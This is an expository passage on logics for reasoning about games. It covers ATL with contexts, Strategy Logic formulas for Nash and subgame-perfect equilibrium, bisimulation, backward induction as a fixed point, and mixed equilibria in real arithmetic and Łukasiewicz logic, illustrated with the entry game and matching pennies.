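The first operator assigns every player a strategy. If player i's goal fails under these strategies, ⟨·i·⟩ varies only i's strategy, and the formula requires that no such change achieves the goal.

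Contexts are useful for more than equilibrium. A server S that shares a resource among clients may need a policy that never lets two clients in at once but always leaves each client some way to get access. The formula is

⟨·S·⟩G(exclusive ∧ ⋀ᵢ ⟨·i·⟩F accessᵢ),

where "exclusive" means that at most one client has access and i ranges over the clients. The server's policy has to stay in force while each client looks for a strategy, which is what ATL cannot express. Laroussinie and Markey also prove that, once contexts are available, requiring an operator ⟨·C·⟩ directly before every temporal operator costs no expressive power. ATL* is stronger than ATL, but the corresponding two logics with contexts are equally expressive.

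### Strategy Logic

Strategy Logic has variables for strategies. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it in 2007 for two players who take turns. In their version, ∃x∀y ψ(x, y) means that player 1 has a strategy x such that, for every strategy y of player 2, the run resulting from x and y satisfies ψ. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended the logic to any number of players and to simultaneous moves. It also separated the choice of a strategy from its use by a player. In the 2007 version, two players could not share a strategy, and neither could change strategy during play without forcing the other to change too.

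The formulas of the extended logic are built from basic statements with

- the connectives ¬, ∧ and ∨;
- the temporal operators X and U, from which F and G can be defined;
- the quantifiers ∃x and ∀x over strategies;
- the binding (i, x), which makes player i follow the strategy x.

A formula is true or false at a state under an assignment, which gives a strategy to each variable and player that needs one:

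- ∃xφ is true if φ is true for at least one choice of strategy for x;
- ∀xφ is true if φ is true for every such choice;
- (i, x)φ is true if φ is true after player i takes over the strategy assigned to x.

The operators X and U mean the same as in ATL, but they apply only when the assignment gives every player a strategy and so fixes a single run. After any history along this run, each variable and player keeps only the part of their strategy that applies to continuations of that history.

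The ATL formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G¬fail, in a game with three players, becomes

∃x∃y∀z (1, x)(2, y)(3, z) G¬fail.

If we replace (2, y) with (2, x), players 1 and 2 must use the same strategy, since (1, x) assigns x to player 1. If we move ∃y after ∀z, player 2, but not player 1, can choose a strategy in response to player 3's.

In *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden (2014) instead store each player's current strategy in the state of the system. Their logic can then express what follows from a player's information together with the strategy that player is using. They also apply it to equilibria.

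### The equilibrium formula

In Strategy Logic, the definition of equilibrium can be assembled in four steps. Suppose every player already has a strategy.

1. γᵢ means that player i's goal is true on the resulting run.
2. ∃y (i, y)γᵢ means that i has some strategy that achieves the goal against the others' present strategies. The binding changes i's strategy and nobody else's.
3. ∃y (i, y)γᵢ → γᵢ means that if i could achieve the goal in this way, i already achieves it. So i has no reason to deviate.
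4. To express that an equilibrium exists, we require this of all n players and quantify over the strategies they start with:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ (∃y (i, y)γᵢ → γᵢ).

We can test the formula on matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails at a starting state. The next state satisfies p if the coins match and ¬p if they differ, and nothing changes after that. Player 1's goal is Xp and player 2's is X¬p. For any two strategies assigned to x₁ and x₂, only the first moves matter.

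- If the coins match, X¬p is false. But player 2 could have shown the other side, so ∃y (2, y)X¬p is true, and the implication for player 2 fails.
- If the coins differ, Xp is false, but ∃y (1, y)Xp is true, and the implication for player 1 fails.

No choice of x₁ and x₂ makes both implications true, so the equilibrium formula is false. The quantifiers range only over deterministic strategies, which excludes the even mix of heads and tails.

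Longer play does not always produce an equilibrium. Mogavero and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors in which ties lead to another round and each player's goal is to win eventually. This game has no equilibrium either, because in every profile at least one player fails to win, and that player could have won in the first round by picking the move that beats the opponent's first move.

### Dominant strategies and subgame-perfect equilibrium

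A dominant strategy is a best response to everything the other players might do. With two players, player 1 has one if

∃x∀z (2, z)(∃y (1, y)γ₁ → (1, x)γ₁).

The formula is true when player 1 has a strategy x such that, for every strategy z of player 2, x achieves player 1's goal against z if any strategy does. If the quantifiers were reversed to ∀z∃x, the formula would be true in every game, because player 1 could pick a different x for each z.

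A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that remains an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the profile itself would never produce. Strategy Logic can express this by letting arbitrary strategies z₁, …, zₙ take play to any point and then giving the players their original strategies back:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀z₁ … ∀zₙ (1, z₁) … (n, zₙ) G (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ (∃y (i, y)γᵢ → γᵢ).

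This works because the strategies x₁, …, xₙ advance with the play, so each player continues with the instructions for the history that has occurred. The formula evaluates goals from the current point onwards, so if a goal such as Fφ may already have come true, the states need to record that it has.

The entry game shows the difference between equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this version, the firms move in turn, play stays forever at "out", "war" or "peace" once it gets there, and two goals replace the payoffs. The entrant wants F peace, and the incumbent wants G¬war. The profile (stay out, fight) is an equilibrium because the incumbent achieves its goal and the entrant cannot achieve its own by entering, which would lead to war. But the profile is not subgame-perfect, because if the strategies z₁ and z₂ have brought about entry, the incumbent's plan leads to war, which accommodating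 would avoid. The profile (enter, accommodate) achieves both goals and is subgame-perfect. Entering and accommodating are also dominant strategies.

### Bisimilar games with different equilibria

Bisimilar structures satisfy the same formulas of ordinary temporal logics, so verification tools merge equivalent parts of a system to save work. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018) found in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* that merging can destroy an equilibrium. In concurrent game structures, each step that a bisimulation has to match is a combination of moves by all the players.

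Their example has three players. Player 1 wants p to be true at some point, player 2 wants the same for q, and player 3 wants neither ever to be true. In the first round, players 1 and 2 each choose a or b. If both choose a, play is over and player 3 has won. If only one of them chooses b, there is a second round. (The case where both choose b does not affect the argument.)

In the second round, player 3 picks player 1 or player 2 as an opponent and in effect plays matching pennies against them with the letters a and b. Player 3 wins if the letters match, and the opponent wins if they differ. p becomes true if player 1 wins, and q becomes true if player 2 wins. The player whom player 3 did not pick cannot win.

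In one version of this game, the second round starts at a state s if player 1 chose b and at a different state s′ if player 2 chose b. The same moves are available at s and s′ and have the same effects, so the two states are bisimilar. The other version merges them into one state.

With separate states, there is an equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 choose a, and player 3 plans to pick player 2 as the opponent at s and player 1 at s′. If player 1 or player 2 chooses b instead, that player is the only one who cannot win the second round, so neither of them gains by deviating.

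With the merged state, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Player 3's strategy depends on the states visited so far, which no longer show who chose b, so player 3 has to plan for a single opponent and a single letter. If both of the others choose a, that opponent can choose b instead and then win with the other letter. If play reaches the second round, the loser of the matching-pennies game would do better by changing letters.

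The equilibrium formula of Strategy Logic is therefore true in one version of the game and false in the other, so Strategy Logic can distinguish bisimilar games. Since ATL* cannot, no ATL* formula expresses that an equilibrium exists for these three goals.

Gutierrez and colleagues trace the problem to what strategies may depend on and prove that three other kinds of strategy restore invariance. The table shows what happens in the example.

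| A strategy may depend on | Equilibrium with separate states? | Equilibrium with the merged state? |
|---|---|---|
| the states so far | yes | no |
| all players' moves so far | yes | yes |
| which basic statements have been true so far | no | no |
| the states so far, but with the same move after bisimilar histories | no | no |

If players can see past moves, player 3 knows who deviated in both versions. Under the last two conditions, player 3 does not know in either version, because s and s′ satisfy the same basic statements and are bisimilar. All three remedies make the versions agree, but the game has an equilibrium under some and not others, so the choice between them depends on what the players in a given system can observe.

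With two players, it is always clear who deviated. Gutierrez and colleagues show that in two-player games with temporal formulas as goals, if one of two bisimilar structures has an equilibrium, so does the other, even when strategies depend on the states visited so far. The result fails if goals can also refer to the players' moves.

### Players with nothing to lose

Enqvist and Goranko (2021), in *The temporal logic of goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, object that Nash equilibrium poorly suits goals that a player either achieves or does not. A player who loses at an equilibrium would also lose with any other strategy, and so has no reason to keep the current one. In the entry game with two goals, the entrant fails at (stay out, fight) whether it enters or not. If it enters, a price war follows and the incumbent fails too. The incumbent's success therefore depends on a choice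 that makes no difference to the entrant.

One response is to keep equilibrium and add a condition. Mogavero and colleagues define a stability condition under which no player can spoil another's success while leaving their own result unchanged. The profile (stay out, fight) violates it, since the entrant could enter and make the incumbent fail without changing its own result. Laroussinie and Markey give a formula for winning secure equilibria, in which all players achieve their goals and nobody can make another player fail without failing too. The profile (enter, accommodate) qualifies. The incumbent could make the entrant fail only by fighting, and then it would fail too.

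Enqvist and Goranko propose a stronger concept, co-equilibrium, in which each player's strategy achieves that player's goal even if all the others deviate. Every co-equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because players who achieve their goals cannot do better. But (enter, accommodate) is not a co-equilibrium, because the entrant's strategy does not prevent the incumbent from fighting. If each player has only an individual goal, a co-equilibrium exists exactly when every player can force their own goal, so none exists in a game that only one player can win.

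The idea becomes more useful when groups have goals as well. The logic of coalitional goal assignments has formulas of the form

⟨[C₁ ▷ γ₁, …, Cₖ ▷ γₖ]⟩,

which are true if there is a single strategy profile in which, for each listed coalition, the members' own strategies guarantee the coalition's goal whatever everyone else does. With one coalition, this is the forcing operator of ATL. With several overlapping coalitions, the same strategies have to serve several purposes.

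For example, Alice and Bob each have a server protected by a password, and they want to exchange passwords without trusting each other. Let Hₐ mean that Alice has access to Bob's data, and H_b that Bob has access to Alice's. The formula is

⟨[{Alice, Bob} ▷ F(Hₐ ∧ H_b), {Alice} ▷ G(H_b → Hₐ), {Bob} ▷ G(Hₐ → H_b)]⟩.

If both follow the plan, both eventually get access. If Bob departs from it, Alice's part still ensures that Bob never has access while Alice has none, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The ATL formula ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩F(Hₐ ∧ H_b) would allow a plan in which Alice sends her password first and Bob could then withhold his.

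The language can also describe ordinary equilibria for win-or-lose goals. A player who loses at an equilibrium does so because the others' strategies already block that player's goal. The equilibrium (stay out, fight), for example, makes this formula true:

⟨[{incumbent} ▷ G¬peace, {entrant, incumbent} ▷ G¬war]⟩.

The incumbent's strategy prevents the entrant from achieving its goal, and the two strategies together achieve the incumbent's goal. Strategies in this logic can depend on past moves as well as states, so a player can tell who has deviated.

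Another reply to the objection is to grade the goals. Instead of one goal, each player i has a goal γᵢ(v) for each payoff v, meaning "i gets at least v", much like the payoff statements in CATL. The equilibrium condition then has one implication for each player and payoff:

⋀ᵢ ⋀ᵥ (∃y (i, y)γᵢ(v) → γᵢ(v)).

A deviation is an improvement exactly when it reaches some level that the present run does not. For the entrant, "at least 1" is F peace, and "at least 0" is F(out ∨ peace). At (stay out, fight), the entrant reaches "at least 0" and would lose that level by entering, so it now has a reason to stay out. Enqvist and Goranko accept equilibrium for such graded goals but consider co-equilibrium too strong.

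Grading removes ties caused by describing preferences too coarsely, but not ties in the payoffs themselves. At (stay out, fight), the incumbent still gets 2, and it would also get 2 if it switched its plan to accommodating. After that switch, the entrant would do better by entering.

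## How do logics define backward induction in games with turns?

At (stay out, fight), the incumbent never has to act, so either plan gives it the same payoff. Backward induction, which works from the end of the tree to the root, determines what the incumbent would do if it did have to act.

### Solving the entry game from the end

After entry, the incumbent gets −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating, so it accommodates. The entrant can therefore expect 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. The result is (enter, accommodate). The other pure equilibrium, (stay out, fight), rests on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. The same reasoning rules out the mixed equilibria in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight with a probability of at least one half, because any chance of fighting would lower the incumbent's expected payoff once the entrant was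 in.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the same answer. It requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a position and everything that can follow it. In the subgame after entry, accommodating is the only equilibrium. Strategy Logic can express subgame-perfect equilibrium for endless play.

Subgame perfection compares whole strategies and backward induction compares single moves, but the two agree in finite trees. Suppose a player could gain in some subgame by changing several moves. If the last change is not an improvement by itself at the position where it occurs, the player loses nothing by undoing it. Since the changes together produce a gain, undoing them one by one in this order must eventually reach a change that is an improvement by itself. Balkenborg and Winter (1997) note this agreement for finite games of perfect information, and also that the solution is unique when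 the payoffs are in "generic position", which holds if no player is indifferent between two endpoints. Kaminski (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, extends the procedure to games with imperfect information, endless play or infinitely many actions by working backwards from subgame to subgame.

### A formula for best moves

To describe the solution in modal logic, we add a relation "best" to the tree, which selects one move at each position where play continues. The formula ⟨best*⟩φ is true at a position if φ is true there or at some position that play can reach from there by best moves alone. Van Benthem, van Otterloo and Roy proved that, in finite trees without ties, backward induction gives the only such relation that makes this formula true at every position, for every player i and whatever positions p is true at:

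(turnᵢ ∧ ⟨best*⟩(end ∧ p)) → [move]⟨best*⟩(end ∧ ⟨≥ᵢ⟩p).

Suppose it is i's turn and best moves lead to an endpoint where p is true. The formula then requires that, after any move i could make now, best moves lead to an endpoint that is no better for i than some p-endpoint. This requirement is strictest when p is true only at the endpoint that best play reaches. Then i must have no other move that, followed by best play, leads to an outcome i prefers. Bonanno and Dégremont, in *Logic and Game Theory*, explain the formula as meaning that no player can gain by deviating alone at any stage.

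The entry game has four candidate relations, one for each profile. The table compares the mover's payoff from the selected move with the payoff from the alternative, assuming play then continues as selected.

| Selected moves | Entrant at the root | Incumbent after entry |
|---|---|---|
| **stay out, fight** | true (0 against −1) | false (−1 against 1) |
| **stay out, accommodate** | false (0 against 1) | true (1 against −1) |
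| **enter, fight** | false (−1 against 0) | false (−1 against 1) |
| **enter, accommodate** | true (1 against 0) | true (1 against −1) |

At the endpoints it is nobody's turn, so the formula is trivially true there. Only the profile (enter, accommodate) makes the formula true at every position. Under (stay out, fight), the formula is false only at a position that play never reaches, which is why this profile can still be a Nash equilibrium.

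### Best moves as a fixed point

The modal formula tests a given relation but does not construct one. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant (2010), in *Game Solution, Epistemic Dynamics and Fixed-Point Logics*, define the relation in first-order fixed-point logic. This logic has variables for positions and quantifiers over them, and its fixed points can be relations between positions. (Those of the μ-calculus are always sets of positions.) Their definition is

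best(s, t) = νM,st.( move(s, t) ∧ ⋀ᵢ( turnᵢ(s) → ∀r( move(s, r) → ∃d∃e( end(d) ∧ M*(t, d) ∧ end(e) ∧ M*(r, e) ∧ d ≥ᵢ e )))).

Here M is a set of moves still under consideration, and M*(t, d) means that play can get from t to d by zero or more moves in M. A move from s to t survives if, for every alternative r, some endpoint d reachable from t is at least as good for the mover as some endpoint e reachable from r. So a move drops out only if an alternative dominates it, meaning that every outcome still possible after the alternative is better for the mover than every outcome still possible after this move.

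M never occurs under a negation, so a greatest fixed point exists, as in the μ-calculus. We compute it by starting with all moves and repeatedly deleting the dominated ones.

| Stage | Entrant's remaining moves | Incumbent's remaining moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | stay out, enter | fight, accommodate |
| **Round 1** | stay out, enter | accommodate |
| **Round 2** | enter | accommodate |
| **Round 3** | no change | no change |

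In round 1, neither of the entrant's moves dominates the other, because entering could still lead to −1 or to 1. Once fighting is eliminated, entering leads only to 1 and so dominates staying out. In larger trees, too, elimination identifies the correct moves near the endpoints first and then those further up.

### What to do about ties

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, changes the entry game so that the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and accommodating after entry. In our version, a price war would then give (−1, 1) instead of (−1, −1). The simplest form of backward induction stops here, because the entrant cannot use it to predict how the incumbent will respond.

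The fixed-point definition keeps all four moves in this game. The incumbent is indifferent between its two moves, so entering could give the entrant −1 or 1, while staying out gives it 0. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant also describe a less cautious version, in which players assume the worst whenever an opponent is indifferent. The entrant would then expect a price war and stay out. If it instead assumed that an indifferent incumbent would be kind, it would enter. The payoffs do not determine which assumption is right, so each version of the algorithm assumes something about how players treat one another.

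A relation between positions also loses some information about ties. The game with the indifferent incumbent has two subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies, (stay out, fight) and (enter, accommodate). The four surviving moves combine into four profiles, and the relation does not show which two are equilibria. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant leave a definition in terms of sets of profiles as a challenge for logics over richer models.

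The worst-case version is harder to define because a deleted move may have to be restored later, which a greatest fixed point cannot do. In one of their examples, A chooses between two positions where E moves next. On the left, E can give A 1 or 3, and prefers to give 3. On the right, E has two moves that give A 2 and one that gives A 3, and likes the last one least. While all of E's moves are still under consideration, the left guarantees A only 1 and the right guarantees 2, so A's move to the left is deleted. Once E's inferior moves are deleted too, the left guarantees 3 and the right still guarantees 2, so A's move to the left has to be restored.

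In a finite tree, recursion from the endpoints still determines a unique answer. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant state that inflationary fixed-point logic, which drops the restriction on negation, can define the worst-case relation by computing several relations together. By a theorem of Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah, ordinary first-order fixed-point logic can define it too, although the stages of the computation may no longer match those of the algorithm.

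For the cautious version, a small change to the modal formula is enough:

(turnᵢ ∧ ⟨best⟩[best*](end → p)) → [move]⟨best*⟩(end ∧ ⟨≥ᵢ⟩p).

The relation "best" may now select several moves at one position. If one of these moves can lead only to p-endpoints under best play, every available move must have some possible result that is no better for i than some p-endpoint. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant asked in 2010 whether the modal logic of moves, preferences and best moves has a complete axiomatisation and whether it is decidable. They suspected that rationality might make the logic hard, because rationality links moves and preferences in a grid-like pattern, and such patterns make some logics of knowledge and time undecidable.

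### Announcements, beliefs and predictions

Two other accounts of backward induction describe players thinking about the game before they play it. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant prove that both agree with the fixed-point computation at every stage, as well as in the final result.

In the first account, the players repeatedly consider the statement "nobody has made a dominated move to get here" and discard the positions where it is false. In the entry game, this removes "war". In the smaller tree, staying out is now dominated, so considering the statement again removes "out". The statement is then true at every remaining position, which makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

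The second account changes only how plausible the players find each endpoint, without deleting any. The players start with no ranking. They then rank "peace" above "war", because the incumbent would do better by accommodating. The most plausible result of entering is now better for the entrant than staying out, so both endpoints after entry move above "out". The final order, from most to least plausible, is peace, war, out. "War" ends up above "out" because the players rank whole moves at the root, so both endpoints after entry move up together and keep their earlier order.

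Earlier work, such as a theorem by Robert Aumann, derived backward induction by assuming that the players' rationality is common knowledge. In these two accounts, the players' deliberation instead produces common knowledge of, or common belief in, their rationality.

In *Branching time, perfect information games, and backward induction*, Bonanno (2001) uses temporal logic instead of a logic of knowledge. He adds players and a notion of prediction to models of branching time, shows that games of perfect information are a special case of these models, and treats a solution as a complete prediction about future play. His main result characterises backward induction syntactically, by the internal consistency of the prediction. In the entry game, "the entrant will stay out, but if it enters there will be a price war" is a complete prediction because it covers both positions where a firm moves.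 It differs from the backward-induction solution, so by Bonanno's theorem it cannot be internally consistent.

### Strategies as programs

In all these accounts, a strategy is a complete list of moves. A chess player cannot write down such a list, but can follow a rule such as "if a pawn can attack two pieces at once, make that move". Ramanujam and Simon, in *A logical structure for strategies*, build strategies for two players from rules of this kind, much as programmers build programs from simple instructions:

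- [ψ ↦ a]ᵢ: when it is player i's turn and ψ is true, play a; otherwise play anything;
- σ₁ + σ₂: make a move that σ₁ or σ₂ allows;
- σ₁ · σ₂: make a move that both σ₁ and σ₂ allow;
- π ⇒ σ: follow σ if all the opponent's moves so far fit the strategy π.

The condition ψ can refer to the past as well as the present. Two kinds of formula describe strategies. The formula (σ)ᵢ : c means that σ allows player i to play c now. The formula σ ⤳ᵢ β means that if i follows σ, then whatever the opponent does, β is true now and at every later position, and σ never leaves i without a move.

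One of their examples involves a punishment. Player 1 first plays a or b, and either choice leads into a loop. On each pass through the loop, player 2 chooses between y, which continues the loop, and x, which ends the game.

| | Player 2 always plays y | Player 2 plays x |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 starts with a** | second best for 1, best for 2 | third best for 1, best for 2 |
| **Player 1 starts with b** | best for 1, second best for 2 | worst for both |

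After b, ending the game would give player 2 their own worst outcome. Player 1 can therefore expect player 2 to continue, and should start with b. But player 2 may care little about the difference between the two outcomes in the lower row, and a great deal about keeping player 1 away from b. Player 2 can then adopt this strategy, where "start" is true at the first position and "choice" is true wherever player 2 chooses between x and y:

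π = ([start ↦ b]₁ ⇒ [choice ↦ x]₂) · ([start ↦ a]₁ ⇒ [choice ↦ y]₂).

If player 1 starts with b, the condition in the first half is met and player 2 must play x. The second half allows any move, because player 1's start does not fit [start ↦ a]₁. If player 1 starts with a, the condition in the second half is met instead, so player 2 must play y, and the first half allows any move. Let "good" be true at the first position and throughout the loop after a, and let "punish" be true at the first position and at every position from b to the end of the game by x. Then π ⤳₂ (good ∨ punish) is true at the first position. The formula [start ↦ a]₁ ⤳₁ ¬worst is true there too, so player 1 can avoid the worst outcome by starting with a.

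Given the stated preferences, the punishment is not a credible threat, and neither is the incumbent's price war. The logic can still describe the punishment because its formulas express what a strategy ensures, not whether following it is rational.

Ramanujam and Simon prove a complete axiomatisation for all game trees of this kind, finite or infinite, over a fixed finite set of moves. The main rule is a form of induction. To prove σ ⤳ᵢ β, one finds a condition α that is true now, implies β, and stays true after every move that σ allows player i and after every move by the opponent. σ must also allow some available move whenever α is true and the game has not ended. The theorem covers formulas about what strategies ensure but not preferences, which enter only through basic statements such as "worst".

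Ramanujam and Simon (2008), in *Dynamic Logic on Games with Structured Strategies*, combine strategies with games. The expression (g₁, π) ; (g₂, σ) means that one player follows π in g₁ and the play continues with σ in g₂, so a player can respond in the second game to what the opponent did in the first. They also give a complete axiomatisation of this logic and prove it decidable. The logic can compare strategies by what they let a player force, with σ at least as good as σ′ for player i if σ guarantees every payoff level that σ′ guarantees. In the entry game, staying out guarantees the entrant 0 and entering guarantees only −1, so staying out counts as better, contrary to backward induction.

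### Surprising moves

Backward induction can lead to an outcome that is worse for both players than another possible outcome. In a small game from van Benthem and Klein, A can end play with payoffs (1, 0) or let E choose between (0, 3) and (2, 2). E would choose (0, 3), so A ends the game, although both would prefer (2, 2).

A deeper objection concerns what players should expect after a move that the solution rules out. One of Osborne's trees illustrates the problem:

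- Player 1 can end the game with D, for payoffs (2, 0), or play C.
- After C, player 2 can end the game with F, for (3, 1), or play E.
- After E, player 1 chooses between G, for (1, 2), and H, for (0, 0).

By backward induction, player 1 would choose G at the end, so player 2 would choose E, so player 1 starts with D. Player 1's strategy is "D, and later G", although playing D means that player 1 never gets to choose G. Osborne suggests reading such a strategy as an intention to play D and a plan to play G if player 1 plays C by mistake.

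Suppose player 1 plays C, which backward induction does not recommend. Player 2 may then doubt that player 1 will follow backward induction at the next turn. If player 2 thinks that G has probability g, then E has an expected payoff of 2g, while F gives 1 for certain, so F is better for player 2 if g is below one half. F gives player 1 a payoff of 3, which is more than D would have given. Player 1 may therefore have chosen C deliberately, if they foresaw this.

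The fixed-point definition excludes such effects because it evaluates each move only by the endpoints that can follow it, so how play reached a position doesn't change what the players expect there. Balkenborg and Winter call the principle behind backward induction "forward knowledge of rationality", meaning that whoever moves knows that later movers will be rational. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant mention two defences of this principle. According to Dov Samet, Aumann's theorem assumes a belief in rationality that survives any evidence against it. Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper use a milder assumption, a true belief in rationality that remains stable as the players learn more.

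Van Benthem and Gheerbrant prefer models that specify how each player revises beliefs after a surprise. A player might interpret an unexpected move as an isolated error, an invitation to cooperate, or a sign that the opponent is an automaton that always moves in the same direction. These interpretations can call for different replies, and the payoffs alone do not determine which interpretation is right. In *Revising predictions*, Bonanno studies the principle that predictions should stay the same, where still possible, as long as events turn out as predicted. This principle does not specify what to predict after a surprise. In *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, Bonanno (2018) avoids the question by characterising the outcomes of Nash equilibrium and backward induction through players' beliefs, without claiming anything about what players would do at positions that play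 does not reach. This characterisation also covers games with several backward-induction solutions.

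## How can formulas describe mixed Nash equilibria?

The formulas for equilibrium so far cover only pure strategies, so none of them describes the one equilibrium of matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. To describe it, a language needs variables for probabilities, as well as addition and multiplication. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities with which the players choose the actions that produce it, and an expected payoff is the sum of each payoff multiplied by the probability of its outcome.

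### Equilibrium as a set of inequalities

In matching pennies, let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads, and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's expected payoff is

pq − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1),

and player 2's is the negative of this.

Expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so, as in Nash's test, we need to compare it only with the payoffs from pure strategies. This leaves four conditions:

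- 2q − 1 ≤ (2p − 1)(2q − 1): player 1 would not gain by always showing heads;
- 1 − 2q ≤ (2p − 1)(2q − 1): player 1 would not gain by always showing tails;
- 1 − 2p ≤ −(2p − 1)(2q − 1): player 2 would not gain by always showing heads;
- 2p − 1 ≤ −(2p − 1)(2q − 1): player 2 would not gain by always showing tails.

To solve the conditions, let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. The first two conditions give y ≤ xy and −y ≤ xy, so |y| ≤ xy. The last two give |x| ≤ −xy. Adding these inequalities gives |x| + |y| ≤ 0, so x = y = 0 and p = q = 1/2.

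The same method works for every finite game. Běhounek, Cintula and colleagues (2018), in *Representing Strategic Games and Their Equilibria in Many-Valued Logics*, write player i's expected payoff as

Eᵢ(p) = Σ uᵢ(s) · p₁(s₁) · … · pₙ(sₙ),

where the sum covers all pure strategy profiles s, and pⱼ(sⱼ) is the probability that player j chooses the strategy sⱼ. A mixed profile is an equilibrium if Eᵢ does not increase when any player i switches to any one of their pure strategies.

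### The language of real numbers

The first-order theory of the real numbers has variables for numbers, addition, multiplication, the relation ≤, the usual connectives, and the quantifiers "for some number" and "for every number". For a game with given rational payoffs, "this profile is an equilibrium" is a conjunction of polynomial conditions in this language. The conditions are that each probability is at least 0, each player's probabilities add up to 1, and no player can raise their expected payoff by switching to a pure strategy.

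In the entry game, let e be the probability that the entrant enters and f the probability that the incumbent plans to fight. The entrant's expected payoff is then e(1 − 2f), and the incumbent's is 2 − e − 2ef.

| Deviation | It does not pay if | This means |
|---|---|---|
| **entrant stays out** | 0 ≤ e(1 − 2f) | e = 0 or f ≤ ½ |
| **entrant enters** | 1 − 2f ≤ e(1 − 2f) | e = 1 or f ≥ ½ |
| **incumbent fights** | 2 − 3e ≤ 2 − e − 2ef | always true |
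| **incumbent accommodates** | 2 − e ≤ 2 − e − 2ef | e = 0 or f = 0 |

The second row requires f to be at least one half if e = 0, and e to be 1 if f = 0. The formula is therefore true only of (enter, accommodate) and the equilibria in which the entrant stays out.

With quantifiers, the language can also describe the equilibria of a game collectively. For example, it has a true sentence for "no equilibrium of the entry game gives the entrant an expected payoff strictly between 0 and 1". It can express forcing too. In matching pennies, player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of v if

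∃p∀q (2p − 1)(2q − 1) ≥ v,

with both quantifiers restricted to numbers from 0 to 1. This is true for v = 0 and false for any higher v.

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every sentence of this language. But the language describes a game only as a collection of numbers, and its polynomials don't explicitly represent the players, their strategies or their goals.

### Goals with more than two truth values

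Boolean games express strategies and goals in propositional logic. Each player controls some variables, choosing whether each is true or false, and has a formula as a goal. In matching pennies, let v₁ mean that player 1 shows heads, and v₂ that player 2 does. Player 1's goal is v₁ ↔ v₂, and player 2's is ¬(v₁ ↔ v₂).

*Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) emphasises that goals can be much shorter than payoff tables. If 20 players control one variable each, a full table has 1,048,576 cells, but the goal "all the variables are true" mentions only 20 variables. But players in a Boolean game can only win or lose, so it cannot represent the entry game, where the payoffs have four different values.

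Marchioni and Wooldridge (2014), in *Łukasiewicz Games*, therefore replace classical logic with a many-valued logic named after Jan Łukasiewicz. Its truth values are numbers from 0 to 1. In their games, the players choose values from a finite scale 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1 for their variables, and a player's payoff is the truth value of their goal. If φ has the value x and ψ has the value y, the connectives work as follows:

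| Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|
| **¬φ** | 1 − x |
| **φ ⊕ ψ** | x + y, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1 |
| **φ & ψ** | x + y − 1, or 0 if this is negative |
| **φ ∧ ψ** | the smaller of x and y |
| **φ → ψ** | 1 − x + y, or 1 if this is greater than 1 |

If the only values are 0 and 1, these are the connectives of classical logic, with ⊕ as "or" and both & and ∧ as "and". Boolean games are thus a special case.

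In Łukasiewicz logic, the formula v₁ ↔ v₂ has the value 1 − |v₁ − v₂|. With the same goals as before, matching pennies becomes a game in which player 1 wants to choose a number close to player 2's, and player 2 wants to choose one far from player 1's. The game still has no pure equilibrium, because player 1 can always match player 2's number exactly and player 2 can always move away from a match. It does have mixed equilibria, including one in which each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every number then gives either player an expected payoff of one half, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

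Implication is what makes these logics useful for equilibrium, because φ → ψ has the value 1 exactly when the value of φ is at most that of ψ. Let φᵢ be player i's goal, and let φᵢ[a] be the same formula with the values from strategy a in place of the variables that i controls. Then

φᵢ[a] → φᵢ

has the value 1 exactly when player i would not gain by switching to a. A pure profile is an equilibrium if it gives the value 1 to the conjunction of these formulas for all players and all their strategies. Marchioni and Wooldridge used a more complicated formula of this kind to express that a pure equilibrium exists.

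### Which games fit?

In a Łukasiewicz game, the players' options and the payoffs come from the same scale, which excludes many simple games. Suppose three firms each decide whether to adopt a new technology. A firm that adopts it alone gains c, and the other two lose c/2 each. If two firms adopt it, they gain c/2 each and the third loses c. If all or none do, nothing changes. Each firm has two options, but there are five possible payoffs. Běhounek and colleagues solve this by letting the players choose from only some of the truth values. In this example, each firm chooses 0 or 1, and firm 1's payoff formula has the value

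½ + v₁/2 − v₂/4 − v₃/4.

This value lies between 0 and 1, as truth values must. Subtracting one half and multiplying by 2c gives back the original payoffs.

Any rescaling that preserves the order of the payoffs also preserves the pure equilibria. Mixed equilibria also depend on the distances between payoffs, so the rescaling has to be linear, as it is here. If we raised the entrant's payoff for peaceful entry from 1 to 3, the entry game would have the same pure equilibria, but the incumbent would now have to fight with probability at least three quarters to keep the entrant out.

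When players choose from all the numbers between 0 and 1, Łukasiewicz logic also cannot express every payoff function. By a theorem of Robert McNaughton, its formulas express exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. Payoffs in an auction are not continuous, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into the winner. To represent an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, Běhounek and colleagues add constants for rational numbers and a connective that turns every value below 1 into 0. They criticise an earlier attempt by Marchioni and Wooldridge for assuming that all bidders value the object equally, that nobody bids more than this value, and that a tie gives everyone a payoff of 0. They think each assumption makes the game trivial.

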